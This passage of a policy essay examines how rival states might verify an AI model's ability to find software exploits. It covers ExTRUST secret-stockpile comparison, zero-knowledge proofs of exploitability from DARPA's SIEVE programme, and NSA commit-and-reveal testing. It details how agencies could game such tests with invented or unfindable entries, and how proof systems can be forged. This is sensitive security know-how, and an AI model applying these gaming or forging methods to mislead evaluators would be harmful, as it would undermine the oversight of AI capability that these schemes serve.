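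A state could also enter flaws it has only guessed at. If China guesses that Courier's *receive_name* function has an overflow, a match would confirm the guess. The match would also mislead the NSA into thinking that China had an exploit, which might lead the NSA to tell Harrow about the flaw. But guessing this way is much slower than checking guesses against published hashes. With 1,000 places on its list, China would need about 10,000 runs to try every possible Courier entry, and ExTRUST doesn't let a state remove old entries to make room for new ones.

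### Grading a model against secret flaws

Reinhold and colleagues designed ExTRUST to shrink stockpiles, but states could adapt it to decide when to halt AI development by entering the flaws a model finds as another list. In this version, which nobody has built, the circuit would count how many of each state's secret flaws the model had rediscovered and reveal only whether either count had reached an agreed share of that state's stockpile.

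Suppose the trigger in the example is the rediscovery of half of either state's entries. The model finds Courier's check, the VPN flaw (described as the American analyst described it) and one of the two flaws that only the NSA holds. That makes three of the five American entries, so the result is "yes", and both states learn that the halt should begin without seeing each other's lists. If the tester later discloses its finds, though, China can see that only one matches its own entries and infer that the NSA held at least three of the disclosed flaws.

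Checking a model's finds against agencies' stockpiles would measure the danger better than a public benchmark, because it tests the model on flaws that experts found hard and that software makers still haven't fixed. But each agency would choose its own entries, so one that opposed a halt could enter only flaws it knew the model couldn't find, or make some up. Repeated tests would also reveal more about the stockpiles, because a tester could change one find at a time and see whether the result changed. The treaty would therefore have to limit the number of runs. The disclosure rule would also have to apply, because the tester would still hold the model's finds.

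### Proving that an exploit exists

A zero-knowledge proof, a different cryptographic tool, could expose made-up entries. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, as *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains. Here the statement would be "I have an input that makes Courier do something forbidden".

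DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on proving that an exploit works without revealing it, through a programme called SIEVE. The programme aimed to help researchers whose warnings software makers ignore. *Cheesecloth* (2023), a paper on one of the resulting tools, explains that publishing a flaw can harm users, but reporting it privately lets the company put off fixing it. Josh Baron, who managed SIEVE, told SC Media to imagine the software as a circuit that outputs one if the exploit works and zero otherwise. The researcher proves that she has an input that produces a one, without revealing the input.

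For Courier, the two sides would first agree on the exact program and the forbidden outcome, such as the server running a command without a login. The analyst then runs her exploit in private and records every processor step and every use of memory. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, turn such a record into a long list of conditions. Each step must follow from the one before by the processor's rules, each reading of memory must return the last value written there, and the run must reach the forbidden outcome. (The Green in question is Matthew Green, who also expects exploitable flaws to run out.)

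The analyst must now show that her record meets the conditions without handing it over. In the method that Green and colleagues use, her computer splits the record among several imaginary participants, simulates a multi-party computation between them, and locks in what each one did. The verifier then picks one participant at random to stay hidden and inspects the rest. The hidden participant's share keeps the record secret, but a forged record would probably leave an inconsistency in the parts the verifier sees. If a forged record has a one-in-two chance of passing each round, its chance of passing 40 rounds is less than one in a trillion.

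SIEVE's teams made this work on real but small programs. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) reports that the company Galois proved a known flaw in GRIT, an image converter for the Game Boy Advance, in about eight minutes. The security company Trail of Bits proved it could open a smart lock without showing how. Its statements ranged from 86 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes, and a desktop computer verified them in 23 to 256 seconds. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* reports that the GRIT proof took 1 minute 33 seconds by March 2024, down from 17 minutes in October 2020. Galois also tested its tool on Heartbleed.

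Large programs are much harder to handle. Green and colleagues could prove 216 processor instructions a second, at 119 kilobytes each. Proving an exploit that ran for a billion instructions, which take a modern computer less than a second, would have required 54 days and 119 terabytes. Newer tools are faster, and many exploits need far fewer steps, but proving a whole phone exploit chain would still take a lot of work. The method also can't cover attacks that depend on physical quirks of memory chips or hidden behaviour inside a processor.

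### What a proof gives away, and how it can fail

A proof of this kind hides the exploit but usually reveals which program it targets. If an agency proved it could break into Courier, every rival would search Courier's code for the flaw, with help from AI models. The proof also reveals roughly how long the exploit takes to run, unless the prover pads the run with extra steps.

A Google disclosure tested how long a method stays secret once a proof that it works is published. Google's researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to use fewer resources to break the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say that Google consulted the US government and published a zero-knowledge proof of the result instead of the method. PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits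 for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that others reproduced the method and improved on it within two months. They might have succeeded without the proof, but they knew that a solution existed and how good it was. A rival searching Courier for a flaw after a similar proof would have the same advantage.

The proof system can also have vulnerabilities. In Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a researcher describes forging a proof that Google's original software accepted. Google's program simulated a secret design and counted its most resource-intensive operations. The researcher fed it malformed instructions that made it carry out nearly six million of those operations and count none. Google fixed the program, and its scientific result still stands. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs move trust from human experts to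 programming languages, compilers and proof systems. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) points out that a faulty compiler can turn correct code into a different program, and the proof will then be valid for the wrong one. It also reports that in September 2026 a payment system called Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal because of a bug in the proof software it relied on, although Payy's own part was correct.

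Even with perfect software, somebody has to choose the right statement to prove. If the two sides define the forbidden outcome badly, the analyst can prove something true that has nothing to do with breaking in. A treaty's technical staff would have to settle that definition for each program.

A laboratory could use these proofs to show that it has a working exploit for current software, which would be good evidence that someone there, human or model, can produce one. Proving that the model found it would require proving the model's own computation, which is vastly larger than Courier's. The laboratory couldn't use the same method to prove that its model is unable to find an exploit, which a government wanting to avoid a halt would need to show.

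States could also attach a proof to each ExTRUST entry showing that the flaw is real. That would stop an agency from inventing flaws, but the agency could still choose real ones that the model was unlikely to find. To avoid naming the product, the agency would have to prove that the exploit works on one of, say, 50 listed programs, which would take more computation. No one has combined ExTRUST with such proofs.

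### When an agency runs the test

The NSA already runs a classified test for the American government. Cryptography cannot force the agency to choose a fair set of problems, but the agency could let outsiders check its choice later. Before testing a model, it could publish hashes of 100 secret flaws, adding a long random number to each flaw before hashing so that nobody could guess the contents. After the test, it would announce how many the model had found. As software makers patched the flaws, the agency would reveal them, and outsiders could run a stored copy of the model on the old software to see whether the announced score was plausible.

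Checking would be slow when exploits last a long time. After a year, outsiders could check about 14 of the 100 at the pre-AI loss rate, or about 86 at the highest rate in the earlier example, but the model would be out of date by then. The NSA would also have to admit which flaws it had kept from American companies, including any that criminals had used in the meantime.
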